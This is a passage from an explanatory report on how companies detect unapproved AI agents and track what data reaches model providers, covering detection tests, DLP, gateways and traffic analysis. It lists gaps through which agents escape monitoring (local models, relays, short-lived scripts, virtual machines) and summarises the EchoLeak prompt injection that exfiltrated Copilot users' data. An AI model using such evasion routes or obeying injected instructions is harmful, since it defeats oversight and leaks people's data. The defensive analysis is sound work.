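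Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, describe a way to hide that name, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026. With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a connection starts like this:

1. The operator of the shared servers publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS.
2. The program writes its real Client Hello, with the model provider's name, and encrypts it with the key.
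3. The program places the encrypted message inside an outer Client Hello, which carries a harmless public name, such as the operator's own.
4. The operator's server decrypts the inner message and directs the connection to the right site.

The network monitor logs the public name, which is the same for every site in the group. The log shows that the laptop contacted the delivery network, but not whether r.osei was reading the news or sending warranty claims to a model.

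Rescorla and colleagues point out that even with ECH, an unencrypted DNS lookup can reveal the destination, and so can an address that only one service uses. But if the program also encrypts its lookups and the address is shared, the network monitor has little left to identify the destination with. An ECH field doesn't prove that a program is hiding a name, because some programs routinely send a dummy version.

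Unlike an outside observer, an employer can disable ECH on its own computers through group policy, a central setting, as long as the programs follow it. It can also decrypt traffic at a proxy, which raises the separate issue of inspecting content (see *How can a company tell what data went to a model provider?*). If the proxy doesn't support ECH, it responds as though the laptop had requested the public name. The program may then retry or fail to connect, depending on whether it accepts the proxy's certificate for that name.

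### Services that aren't on the list

A server name is useful only if someone recognises it. Web proxies match names against a catalogue. Canale and Soulis cite Microsoft's, which lists more than 31,000 applications and has separate categories for model providers and MCP servers. According to its documentation, Microsoft can't discover an application that is missing from the catalogue.

Searching logs only for well-known model providers can miss programs that use AI services. In the catalogue that Canale and Soulis compiled for their detector, only 50 of the 184 entries are for model providers. Another 29 are for platforms that host openly available models, 25 for aggregators that resell many providers' models through one interface, and 15 for gateways and relays, which pass requests on to a provider. If r.osei's script used an aggregator, the log would show the aggregator's name whichever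 model he chose. Eight entries are for sites that also have non-AI uses. One is Hugging Face, where people download models and data, so a connection to it doesn't show that a program is using a model.

A catalogue of outside services can't reveal a model that runs on the laptop. With Ollama or a similar program, the script sends its text to a port on the same machine, so the network monitor doesn't detect it. The warranty claims stay on the laptop, but the model can still choose a command that deletes a file or emails a customer, and the log entry would still name r.osei.

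Network monitoring may record the download of a local model, but not its later use. Detecting that use takes evidence from the laptop, such as a program listening on Ollama's usual port or loading a software library made for running models. Both clues depend on knowing the port or library in advance.

### Behavioural twins

Searching for agents by their behavior instead of using the lists would also flag plenty of ordinary software. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, and the laptop's logs record both. But other programs do the same, including the code editors mentioned earlier. When a programmer installs a package with `npm`, for example, the tool downloads files over TLS and may start a shell to run an installation script.

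Canale and Soulis turn this observation into a general argument. They divide what a monitor can observe about a program *p* into two parts:

```
x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))
```

Here β is behaviour, such as the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections, and ι is identity, meaning any text that names the software or the remote service. Two programs are *behavioural twins* if they have the same β but different ι.

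Suppose somebody copies `triage.py` and points the copy at an index of software packages instead of a model. The copy polls a server and passes commands to a shell in the same pattern as the original. Any detector that uses only β therefore classifies both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the copy.

The logic is hard to dispute, but it applies only to programs that match in every behaviour the detector measures. Canale and Soulis accept that a real agent may differ from real automation in its timing. A model's response usually arrives in a stream of small pieces, and the agent often runs a command just after the stream ends. AgentSight similarly looks for events shortly after a response.

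Research on encrypted traffic suggests that such patterns can reveal which agent or model is in use. Canale and Soulis cite AgentPrint, which identifies the agent that produced recorded network traffic. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.866. They also cite a benchmark in which traffic analysis recognised the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy. These methods need a recording point on the network and training data for each agent or model, and they return a probability without identifying the process or the user. The results are still a good reason to read the twin argument narrowly. Connections and process trees alone can't separate an agent from its twin, but a detector that also measured timing might.

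### The Agent Detector test

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program, to detect AI tools by both their behaviour and their identity. It normally scans a laptop every hour, reading the running processes, their connections, the DNS cache (the laptop's memory of recent lookups), installed software, settings and traces of past use. It does not read prompts or documents. If it finds an unapproved tool, it notifies the employee (see *What do record-keeping and privacy law require?*).

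The detector's main rule identifies a process as a home-made agent if it is connected to a model and has started a shell, either directly or through another process. A connection to a provider with its own address range is enough for a medium-confidence finding that the program uses a model, but a connection to a provider on shared addresses gives only low confidence, so the detector also needs evidence of the shell.

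In November 2026 they tested it on one Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, and ran the full set five times. Most of the agents contacted a real service every five seconds with an invalid key, received an error and passed a harmless command to a shell. The harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five ordinary programming tasks and a loop of commands that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

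The evaluation compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One checked only for the file names of known AI products. The other two were behavioural rules that flagged a program if it both had a connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and started a shell. The first rule covered only interpreters such as Python, and the second covered any program.

| Method | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
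|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product file names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents the method found. The behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the `npm` installation. They missed the agent that used a local model and had no outside connection, and an agent that controlled a browser and never started a shell.

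The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Canale and Soulis changed the detector twice after seeing its results on these same cases. The first version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting. The second missed all four agents whose providers use shared addresses, because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. These five of the 21 cases therefore show that the repairs worked, not how the detector would do on programs its makers had never seen.

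The table also counts the majority result over five runs, which hides some variation between runs. Agent Detector found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents.

Another problem is that twins made up a third of the harmless programs, and the behavioural rules wrongly flagged every one. Without the three twins, each rule would have had a single false alarm and a precision of about 0.90. Nobody knows how common such twins are on office laptops, so the gap between 0.70 and 1.00 is weak evidence of how the methods would compare across a company.

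The scoring also counted two of the 12 agents as found even though Agent Detector established only that the program was communicating with a model. Agent Detector reported the same thing about a simple client with no tools, which Canale and Soulis scored separately. This is enough for a company that wants to know which programs use model services, but it doesn't show that a program can act.

Timing helped the detector most. In the main test, it scanned three times within about half a minute of each agent's start, when the DNS cache was fresh and the agent was busy. Canale and Soulis also tested it in less favorable conditions, and those results are more useful for planning than the perfect scores.

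For the first measurement, they used an agent that called its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. They scanned at 40 random moments over about seven minutes. The connection was open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector found the agent in 15 of the 40 (38%, interval 23–54%). It also detected the shell in only four scans, so if the provider had used shared addresses, it might have found the agent about one time in ten.

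Repeated scans would help find a program that runs all day. If each of eight hourly scans had an independent 38% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time. But if r.osei used his script for only one 20-minute stretch a day, an hourly scan would fall within that period on about one day in three, so the chance of finding the script on any given day would be roughly one in eight.

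The second measurement tested the DNS cache. Agents connected to four providers with shared addresses and kept the connections open for six minutes, while the detector scanned every 15 seconds. In three repetitions, the detector never matched a connection to its provider after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. OpenAI's DNS cache entries expire after at most a minute, and the detector recognised the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, 10 seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan would usually miss such a connection. This is a strong argument for publishing dedicated address ranges, which a detector can recognise for as long as the connection lasts.

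Agent Detector missed three kinds of program entirely: ones that reach a model through a relay that isn't identified in the catalogue or the computer's settings, ones that finish before the next scan, and ones that run inside a virtual machine. A report that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a laptop has no unapproved agents.

When run with administrator rights, the detector listed two background services, belonging to the Claude and Codex desktop apps, as active. Both run whether or not anyone is using the app, so an "active" listing doesn't show that the employee was working with it.

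### Proxies, inventories and continuous logs

Many companies already have a web proxy, a software inventory and some kind of process log. They would see `triage.py` in different ways:

| | Web proxy with a catalogue | Software inventory | Continuous process log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made script | A connection to a listed service, but not the script | Only that Python is installed | The script, its lookups and the commands it starts |
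| Model on the laptop | Nothing | The program that runs it, if installed | The process, if a rule recognises it |
| Script that runs for seconds | The connection | Nothing | The script |
| Laptop away from the office | Only with proxy software on the laptop | Still covered | Still covered |
| Installed tool that nobody opens | Nothing | The tool | Nothing |

The proxy is the easiest place to start because one search covers every laptop that uses it. It works best for websites such as ChatGPT, and Agent Detector leaves browser traffic to the proxy by design. The proxy is much weaker for other programs. If r.osei's laptop also had desk-assistant, and both programs used the same provider, the company couldn't use the proxy log to tell approved connections from unapproved ones.

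An inventory is good at finding products. Microsoft's admin centre, for example, now has a shadow AI page in public preview, with a list of named agents that includes Claude Desktop and Ollama. A list like this misses scripts that have no product name. Inventories can also mistake one product for another. An early version of the Agent Detector catalogue reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a laptop that didn't have it, because a different Copilot product had started using the same folder.

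Continuous logging has the best chance of catching the script. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool, can record new processes, network connections and DNS queries, along with the process that made each query. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule to detect any process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. The log would keep the lookup after the DNS cache had deleted it, so a script that ran for only five seconds could still be found hours later.

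They didn't test this rule, so its error rate is unknown. It would still need a catalogue of model services, and the company would have to store and search far more records than an hourly scan produces. But a company with EDR software may already collect similar records. For finding home-made agents, I expect those records to be a better starting point than another inventory.

### How common is shadow AI?

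The broadest figures are more about chatbots than agents. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones (70% against 42%). The study also found that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. An employee can break policy by pasting the wrong document into an approved tool, so the 44% figure doesn't measure only the use of unapproved tools.

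The other figures come from companies that sell related products. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work, but the survey predates most current agents. In IBM's 2025 study, one in five organisations reported a breach involving shadow AI, but the study covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so the figure doesn't show the risk for companies in general.

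The most recent numbers on agents come from Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers. In June 2026 it reported that, of nearly 10,000 developers' environments, 50.8% had at least one MCP server and 43% had two or more AI coding tools. Snyk found some of these servers outside the companies' central inventories, but the percentages also include approved tools. In August it estimated that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use. This estimate comes from customers of its own discovery product, who probably had reason to suspect a problem.

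Canale and Soulis also argue that shadow AI could grow faster than earlier unapproved software, because agents can write new scripts, some of which are also agents. In their model, a company removes a share δ of its unapproved tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ new tools a month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. For example, if the company removed 5% of the tools a month and 10% were agents, the total would grow if each agent created more than one new tool every two months. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they propose a field study to find out how many unapproved agents companies have.

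## How can a company tell what data went to a model provider?

Suppose the appliance maker learns from a process log that `triage.py` contacts a model provider several hundred times a day. The company then knows the program, the user and the destination, but not whether the warranty claims contained customers' phone numbers or only serial numbers, because TLS encrypts the text. To find out, someone has to read the text before the program encrypts it, at a point where the company can decrypt it, or after it reaches the provider.

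Security teams call data sent from the company's systems to an outside service *data egress*. Many use *data loss prevention* (DLP) tools, which look for sensitive content in outgoing data and warn the user or block the transfer. These tools were originally built for email attachments, USB drives and shared cloud folders, where sending a customer file to an outsider is unusual, but AI agents routinely send such files to outside services.

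### Why agents send so much text

When a person pastes a paragraph into a chatbot, she chooses the text, and each paste causes one transfer. An agent sends whatever its tools read, and usually resends it with each later model call. In the complaints case, the text of twelve files left the analyst's laptop three times, although she had pasted nothing.

A DLP tool that checked each request separately would therefore raise three alerts about the refund spreadsheet, although the assistant read it only once. Thirty more model calls could have led to thirty more alerts. The tool can avoid these repeated alerts by comparing each request with earlier ones from the same agent session and checking only the new text.

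Much of the text a company sends to a model provider may be repeated. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that carries PayPal's model calls. Providers can cache the processing of repeated text and charge less for it, and PayPal's best coding workloads reached a cache hit rate of 96%. If that rate counts text rather than requests, only about 4% of the input in those workloads was new. Caching reduces computation, but the program still sends the repeated text.

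Data volume is a poor basis for alerts for the same reason. An alert on any task that sends more than 500 KB would flag the complaints summary and a lot of ordinary programming, but miss a person who pasted a 2 KB customer list.

### Where a company can read the text

A company can read what its laptops send to a model provider by routing the traffic through a decrypting proxy. It installs its own certificate on the laptops so that programs accept the proxy in place of the provider. The proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and sends it on over a new encrypted connection. It can read the prompts of any program whose traffic goes through it, including a short script that the IT department doesn't know about. However, some programs trust only their own list of certificates and fail to connect. Administrators often respond by exempting the destination from decryption, and the proxy then forwards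 traffic to it without reading it.

A browser extension reads what the user types, pastes or uploads on an AI website before the browser encrypts it. The extension doesn't cover desktop apps or scripts.

Endpoint DLP runs on the laptop. Microsoft's version for Windows can warn or block an employee who pastes card numbers into ChatGPT in a browser, and the company can let her override the warning. The trade magazine ITWeb Brainstorm therefore goes too far in claiming that existing DLP controls don't apply when someone pastes a client list into a free AI account. But a rule about pasting isn't triggered when desk-assistant opens the spreadsheet and sends the text itself.

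A model gateway is a company-run program that assistants call instead of the provider. It works like the MCP gateway described earlier, but carries prompts and responses. The provider's export shows what arrived, including text sent from a phone at home, but it covers only the company's accounts and is available only afterwards.

For the complaints task, the five would compare like this:

| Inspection point | What it could read | Can it stop the transfer? | Main gap |
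|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypting proxy | All five requests and responses, if desk-assistant accepts the certificate | Yes | Exempted programs, and laptops that connect without the proxy |
| Browser extension | Nothing, because desk-assistant isn't in the browser | Yes, for websites | Everything outside that browser |
| Endpoint DLP with rules for pasting and uploading | Nothing, because nobody pasted or uploaded anything | Yes, for those actions | Files that a program reads and sends itself |
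| Model gateway | All five requests and responses, plus the credential | Yes | Programs that call the provider directly |
| Provider's export | The conversation, with the cuts described earlier | No | Other accounts, and products outside the export |

To find out which row applies to a given assistant, a company can send made-up sensitive data along the actual route and see what the tools catch, as recommended by Aona AI, which sells controls of this kind. A vendor's list of supported apps isn't enough to determine this.

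### PayPal's gateway

For an approved assistant, the gateway is the best of these points because both the text and the caller's identity pass through it. PayPal's gateway, which is unusually well documented, served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day as of September 2026 (a token is a word or part of a word).

Programs call the gateway with an internal credential and never hold the provider's key. The gateway identifies the person or registered application calling, checks that the caller may use the model, and adds the provider's key. If the policy for that use requires it, a data loss prevention (DLP) layer inspects the prompt before it leaves. This layer combines fixed patterns with a detection model that PayPal hosts internally. The model considers context, because the same date may be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. If the check can't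 finish, the gateway doesn't send the request.

The policy can block the request, mask the sensitive values, or replace each value with a realistic substitute in the same format. With substitution, the gateway puts the original values back when the response returns. In the complaints case, this would protect the addresses in only one of the two transfers. The provider would receive invented home addresses, but the gateway would then restore the real ones in the response, and desk-assistant would email them to the hinge supplier.

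Sasidharan and colleagues write that the DLP layer's accuracy varies with the type of data, and that the layer reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out. They give no error rates. They found that the gateway adds a median delay of 4 milliseconds, but their test covered sign-in, model lookup, credentials and the rewriting of requests, so it is of little use for estimating how much delay inspection adds.

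Each request produces a usage record with the user or application, the platform, the model, the amount of text and the price. An early version of the gateway silently lost some of these records, for example when a queue filled up or a program disconnected early. PayPal now writes them through the proxy's access log, which includes interrupted and rejected requests. The gateway also records which tools the model invoked. PayPal uses this data to suggest removing tools that an agent never needs. It could also help an investigator establish that a model, not the analyst, requested `send_mail`.

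An investigator can't determine from a usage record whether the refund spreadsheet was in a prompt. The company has to store the prompts as well, which creates a large new collection of its most sensitive text. The PayPal component that computes usage metrics reads a copy of each request and response but doesn't save the content.

If r.osei bought his own API key, `triage.py` could bypass the gateway. The company can prevent much of this by allowing only the gateway to connect to model providers from its network. But the gateway then holds the credentials for every provider, which makes it a valuable target, as Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge.

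### Recognising restricted text

Once a tool can read the prompt, it has to check whether the prompt contains anything restricted. The oldest method is pattern matching. Card numbers have a known length and a check digit, so a short rule finds most of them. Pattern matching is less suited to text without a fixed format, such as a paragraph about an unannounced product.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compares pattern matching with a language model trained to classify documents. The 48 patterns classified 52.7% of the test documents correctly, against 95.0% for the model. For passwords and keys, the patterns scored 84% and the model 96%, but for confidential documents, the patterns scored 0% and the model 100%. The patterns also flagged dummy keys in tutorials as real ones. The model's developer ran the comparison, and the test used documents,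 which are tidier than prompts.

*Document fingerprinting* detects copied text. The company registers its restricted files with a tool that stores a short code for each overlapping run of words. If the runs are eight words long, a twenty-word sentence yields 13 codes. Changing the tenth word changes eight of them, but the other five still match. If someone rewrites the whole sentence, none of the codes match.

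This makes fingerprinting better suited to agents than it first appears. When desk-assistant reads a complaint, it normally puts the file's words into the prompt unchanged, so the fingerprints should match if the tool can unpack the request and the assistant hasn't converted the file into something very different. But a fingerprint check on the outgoing email could miss the summary, which may reveal the same facts in new words.

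*Sensitivity labels* mark the file itself, so a tool doesn't have to recognise what is in it. If someone has labelled the refund spreadsheet "Confidential", a tool can refuse to open or send it. Microsoft's DLP can stop Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen labels. If a label also encrypts the file, Copilot can return the contents only if the user has the right to extract them as well as the right to view them.

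A label can carry over to a summary if the software supports it. When Copilot in Word drafts a document from a labelled file, the new document inherits the label, and if there are several source files it takes the label with the highest priority. The user can replace the label, and can remove it unless the company makes labels mandatory. Without such software, text copied out of a file loses the file's label. For example, a homemade script that reads a labelled spreadsheet and sends its rows to a model doesn't send the label. A label also helps only if someone applied the right one.

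The newest method uses a language model to check whether a prompt breaks a policy. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a policy written as a plain text file of 106 lines, with categories such as passwords, personal data and proprietary code. The model responds with allow, block or review. A compliance officer can change the rules by editing a sentence, and Park and colleagues report that their own refinements took about 15 minutes.

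A model can detect a secret that has no fixed format, and it can often detect a paraphrase. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of leaks from agents, an exact match found the leaked information in 88 samples. In another 12, the text gave away something useful although nothing matched exactly. *SafeGPT* (2026) proposes to catch such cases by comparing the meaning of a prompt with the company's internal documents. Rules miss reworded text, but models that judge meaning raise more false alarms, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026).

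Proprietary code is hard to identify with any of these methods. A pattern can find a password in a script, but it can't distinguish the company's pricing formula from a textbook exercise. Coding assistants routinely rename variables and restructure functions, so the code may no longer match its fingerprint even though the formula is unchanged. A classifier may identify what the code does without being able to detect that the company considers it secret.

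### How well does this work on prompts?

Independent tests of commercial DLP products on AI prompts are scarce, and the best published figures come from people testing their own systems. Most detection in company DLP still relies on patterns or keywords, according to Davis's SANS paper *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (2026). In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 433 IT and security professionals, only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organisation had sent to generative AI tools. Among those whose organisations had lost data, 16% said that DLP had blocked the most significant incident before the data left. The 29% figure suggests that many companies couldn't tell what their own tools are missing, though neither figure measures how accurate the detectors are.

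PolicyGuard has the most careful test. Park and colleagues froze the policy and then ran it once on 927 prompts, none from a template they had used while writing it. The policy stopped 96.5% of the sensitive prompts, counting those it sent for review, and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

These results are good, but the prompts were generated from templates, and real employees write messier ones. About a quarter of the sensitive prompts in the full collection were attempts at prompt injection, which is a different problem from data leaving the company. The results also depend heavily on the model that reads the policy. The abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% across four models, but in the results table Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% of sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 14.7% of harmless ones.

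A more basic limitation for agents is that PolicyGuard checks only the prompt that the user submits. In the complaints case, that prompt was one sentence asking for a summary and an email, and it contained nothing restricted. The addresses entered the conversation two model calls later, when a tool returned the spreadsheet. To catch them, the company would have to run the classifier on tool results as well. The classifier's median response time was 0.67 seconds, so checking every call in a task with 200 model calls would add more than two minutes.

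Park and colleagues ran their classifier on Amazon's cloud service. A company that did the same would send every prompt to one outside service to decide whether it may go to another. Hosting the detection model internally, as PayPal does, avoids this.

Even an accurate detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose a company's employees and agents make 200,000 model requests a day, of which 20 contain restricted data. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

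```
restricted requests flagged      0.90 × 20        =     18
restricted requests missed       0.10 × 20        =      2
harmless requests flagged        0.01 × 199,980   ≈  2,000
share of alerts that are right   18 / 2,018       ≈   0.9%
```

Staff would have to review about 112 alerts to find one real case. A more sensitive detector can make this worse. At PolicyGuard's rates, the company would catch about 19 of the 20 real cases but receive about 6,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector in the example could flag at most about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

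Blocking requests instead of raising alerts moves the cost to the employees. If an agent makes 100 model calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a false block, 63% of tasks will hit at least one. In practice the errors won't be independent, because an agent that resends a harmless passage will trigger the same rule again. That repetition helps the reviewers at least, since they can group alerts by agent session and passage. Companies can also reserve the strictest checks for people and folders that handle restricted data, where the base rate is higher. (How many alerts a team can realistically handle comes up under *Can the records be trusted and reviewed?*)

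### What encrypted traffic gives away

An observer who can't decrypt the traffic can still see its size and timing. Many services send each token of a response as soon as it is ready. TLS encrypts the text but roughly preserves the length of each piece, so the stream has a recognisable pattern.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that rhythm reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted responses, and trained classifiers to pick out the responses about money laundering. The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

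McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. For the same number of models, they projected that the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This claim is much shakier, because even if the classifier had made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could still be about one in 3,900. At that rate, with one target conversation in 10,000 and 20% of targets found, there would be roughly 13 false alarms for every real hit. They advise reading the projection conservatively.

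The recordings were also made before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of a response so that the piece's length reveals less. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current methods. Sending several tokens together also helped with most models.

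Agents' traffic reveals more, because searches, pauses and downloads each have their own pattern. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, which uses these patterns to identify agents. The F1 score of 0.866 mentioned earlier comes from a test where all the traffic belonged to 50 known agents. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the test included traffic from unfamiliar agents. AgentPrint could also tell what kind of work an agent was doing, such as searching the web or generating an image, with 94.1% accuracy.

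In the largest comparison, from September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*). From the traffic alone, they identified the model 95.7% of the time and the type of request, such as summarising or writing code, 67.4% of the time. Guessing would have been right 10% and 16.7% of the time, respectively. For groups of agents working together, they identified the type of task up to 86.0% of the time. The abstract gives higher figures for all three results, including the 97.7% that Canale and Soulis quote, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

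All the models in that test ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the classifier always chose from a list that included the correct model. Rewording the prompts cut model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Results would probably be worse on a busy office network with commercial services.

None of this identifies the appliance maker's refund spreadsheet. The classifiers choose among labels they have learned, and they rely largely on how a response streams back rather than on the file that went out. Outgoing size roughly indicates how much text was sent, but any other 196 KB of text would look much the same. Pouryousef and colleagues cite one attack that reconstructs parts of responses and another, NetEcho, that reconstructs prompts too, so encryption may not hide everything. But a plausible reconstruction is weak proof that a particular file left the company, and an employer with a gateway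 can read the prompt directly.

Traffic analysis is more useful to outsiders, such as an internet provider or the operator of a hotel's Wi-Fi, who can record the same patterns and have no better option. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents they used. For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to AI, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For 49 real people, who were asked about their preferences, the figure was 69.1%. Use of a diagnostic agent could similarly hint at an illness. An employer that analysed its own network this way would get poor evidence about its files and would learn things about its staff that it has no need to know.

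### An approved provider isn't proof of approved use

Suppose the appliance maker has a company account with a model provider and allows connections to it. One afternoon r.osei reaches the usage limit on the company account and signs in with his own, an everyday situation that dope.security's *AI DLP*, a vendor's blog post, also describes. The proxy log shows this:

```
PROXY  15:20:11  user=r.osei  host=chat.model-provider.example
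       sent=41 KB
PROXY  15:52:40  user=r.osei  host=chat.model-provider.example
       sent=38 KB
```

He used the company account at 15:20 and his own at 15:52, but the server, the laptop and the name in the log are the same. The conversation on his own account won't appear in the company's export, the company can't delete it, and he will still have it if he leaves.

A decrypting proxy may distinguish company accounts from personal ones, because the request usually contains an account or organisation identifier. Some online services also let a company's proxy add the name of the permitted organisation to each request, and then refuse other accounts. A company without decryption can compare the proxy log with the provider's export. A connection at 15:52 with no matching conversation in the export suggests a personal account, although it could equally come from a product that the export doesn't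 cover.

Even data sent through the company account may break company rules, because the company may have approved the account for drafting letters but not for handling customers' addresses. The *Steganographic Canaries* paper points out that ordinary work and deliberate theft now use the same interface and the same route. It cites a figure from Cyberhaven, a data protection vendor, that 34.8% of the data employees submit to AI tools is sensitive. Cyberhaven decides what counts as sensitive and benefits from a high number, but a much lower share would still mean that a lot of restricted text goes to approved addresses.

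Data can also leak without any mistake by the user. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee a prompt injection. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering an ordinary question, information from the employee's mail, files or chats could end up on the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

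Microsoft had three checks that should have prevented this: a filter for planted instructions, a filter for outside links in Copilot's responses, and a restriction on where the page could load content from. Each had a gap, and together the gaps left a way for data to get out. A list of approved AI services would not have helped, because the employee was using the approved assistant with the company account. A DLP rule about pasting or uploading wouldn't have applied, because she did neither. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. It also published a CVE entry for the flaw, which it declined to do for the missing file names in Copilot's audit log.

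## What happens outside the company's own logs?

PayPal can inspect prompts because they pass through its own gateway. But an assistant that runs in a provider's cloud can read a company's files and pass them to another cloud service without sending anything through the company's network. The company's proxy, gateway and EDR software then have nothing to record, and other organisations hold most of the evidence.

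Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. Even if the bank could afford to log every step, they write, the data is spread across organisations that don't share it. For the appliance maker, four common cases would look roughly like this:

| Where the assistant works | What the company's own equipment records | Who has the fuller record | What the company can obtain |
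|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's servers | The user's visit to the provider's site | The provider | Session records, if the product and plan include them |
| Between two cloud services | Nothing | Each service for its own part, and the provider for the tool calls | Audit logs from the services where it is a customer |
| Inside a supplier's software | A normal connection to that software | The supplier and the supplier's model provider | Whatever the supplier's audit log or contract offers |
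| On an employee's own device | Usually nothing | The provider, under the account the employee used | The conversation, if it was on a company account that the export covers |

### Agents on the provider's servers

The analyst could give the complaints task to a web version of desk-assistant, which runs both the loop and the tools on the provider's servers. The logs might then contain these entries:

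```
PROXY         14:02:09  user=m.terhune
              host=app.model-provider.example  sent=3 KB
FILE SERVICE  14:02:31  user=m.terhune  from=198.51.100.24
              op=read  path=/complaints/q3/refund-disputes.xlsx
MAIL SERVICE  14:03:50  user=m.terhune  from=198.51.100.24
              to=sales@hinge-supplier.example
```

Only her request passed through the proxy. The complaints went straight from the cloud file service to the provider, so an investigator who relied on the proxy log would think almost nothing had left the company.

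Unlike the original case, the other two entries show an address that belongs to the provider, 198.51.100.24, whereas the analyst's own clicks would have come from her laptop. If the provider publishes its servers' addresses, as Anthropic does, the company can search its cloud services' logs for them. A match points to the provider but not to a particular agent session, because many customers' agents may share the address.

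The company can't install EDR software or a monitor like AgentSight on the provider's machines, so it can find out which files a script opened there only if the provider kept a record. When a browser runs on the provider's servers, the websites it visits log the provider's address, and the company again needs the provider's records to find out which clicks the model requested.

Customers' access to these records varies between products, even among those from the same vendor (see *What do assistants' own audit logs record and omit?*). For example, Anthropic's compliance export leaves out Claude Code running in the cloud, so a developer who moves a task there from her laptop can unintentionally leave the company without access to the records of that task.

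### Connectors between cloud services

A connector is a stored permission that lets an assistant read from or write to another service. If desk-assistant had connectors for both services, it could copy a complaint from the file service to the hinge supplier's ordering portal. The file service would log a read, the provider would have a record of the two tool calls, and the portal would log an upload. The appliance maker can get the record of the read from its own audit log and perhaps the tool calls from the provider's export, but it has to ask the hinge supplier for the record of the upload.

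The names in the three records may not match, which makes the records harder to join. If an administrator set up the portal connector with her own account or a shared service account, the portal could log that account's name for every employee's uploads.

Some connectors copy files into an index before anyone asks a question. The file service then logs a read during the night, and when the assistant answers a question the next morning, it uses the copy without creating a new entry. An investigator who checked the file log for entries around the time of the question would find none and might wrongly conclude that the assistant hadn't used the file.

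### AI features inside a supplier's software

Suppose the warranty department keeps its claims in a hosted customer service product, and the vendor adds a button that summarises a claim. When an employee clicks it, the laptop connects to the same server as before, and that server sends the claim to a model provider using the vendor's key. A search of the proxy log for AI services wouldn't find this, because the laptop never contacts one. The vendor is the model provider's customer, so the appliance maker has no account there and no export to turn on.

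The company can check the vendor's audit log, but the log may not always separate the AI feature's actions from the user's, as with Datadog's chat assistant. A contract can fill some of the gaps by requiring the vendor to name its model providers, disclose how long each one keeps the text, and search its records for a particular claim on request.

Recipients use these features too. When the complaints summary reaches the hinge supplier, the supplier's mail program might send it to another model to be shortened. The appliance maker's mail log ends at delivery, so it wouldn't record this.

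### Personal devices

If r.osei uses his own phone to ask a chatbot about a warranty claim, the company's access to the conversation depends more on which account he uses than on the phone. The provider's export covers only company accounts, so if he used a personal account, the company would have to ask him for the conversation or, in a serious case, try to obtain it through the courts.

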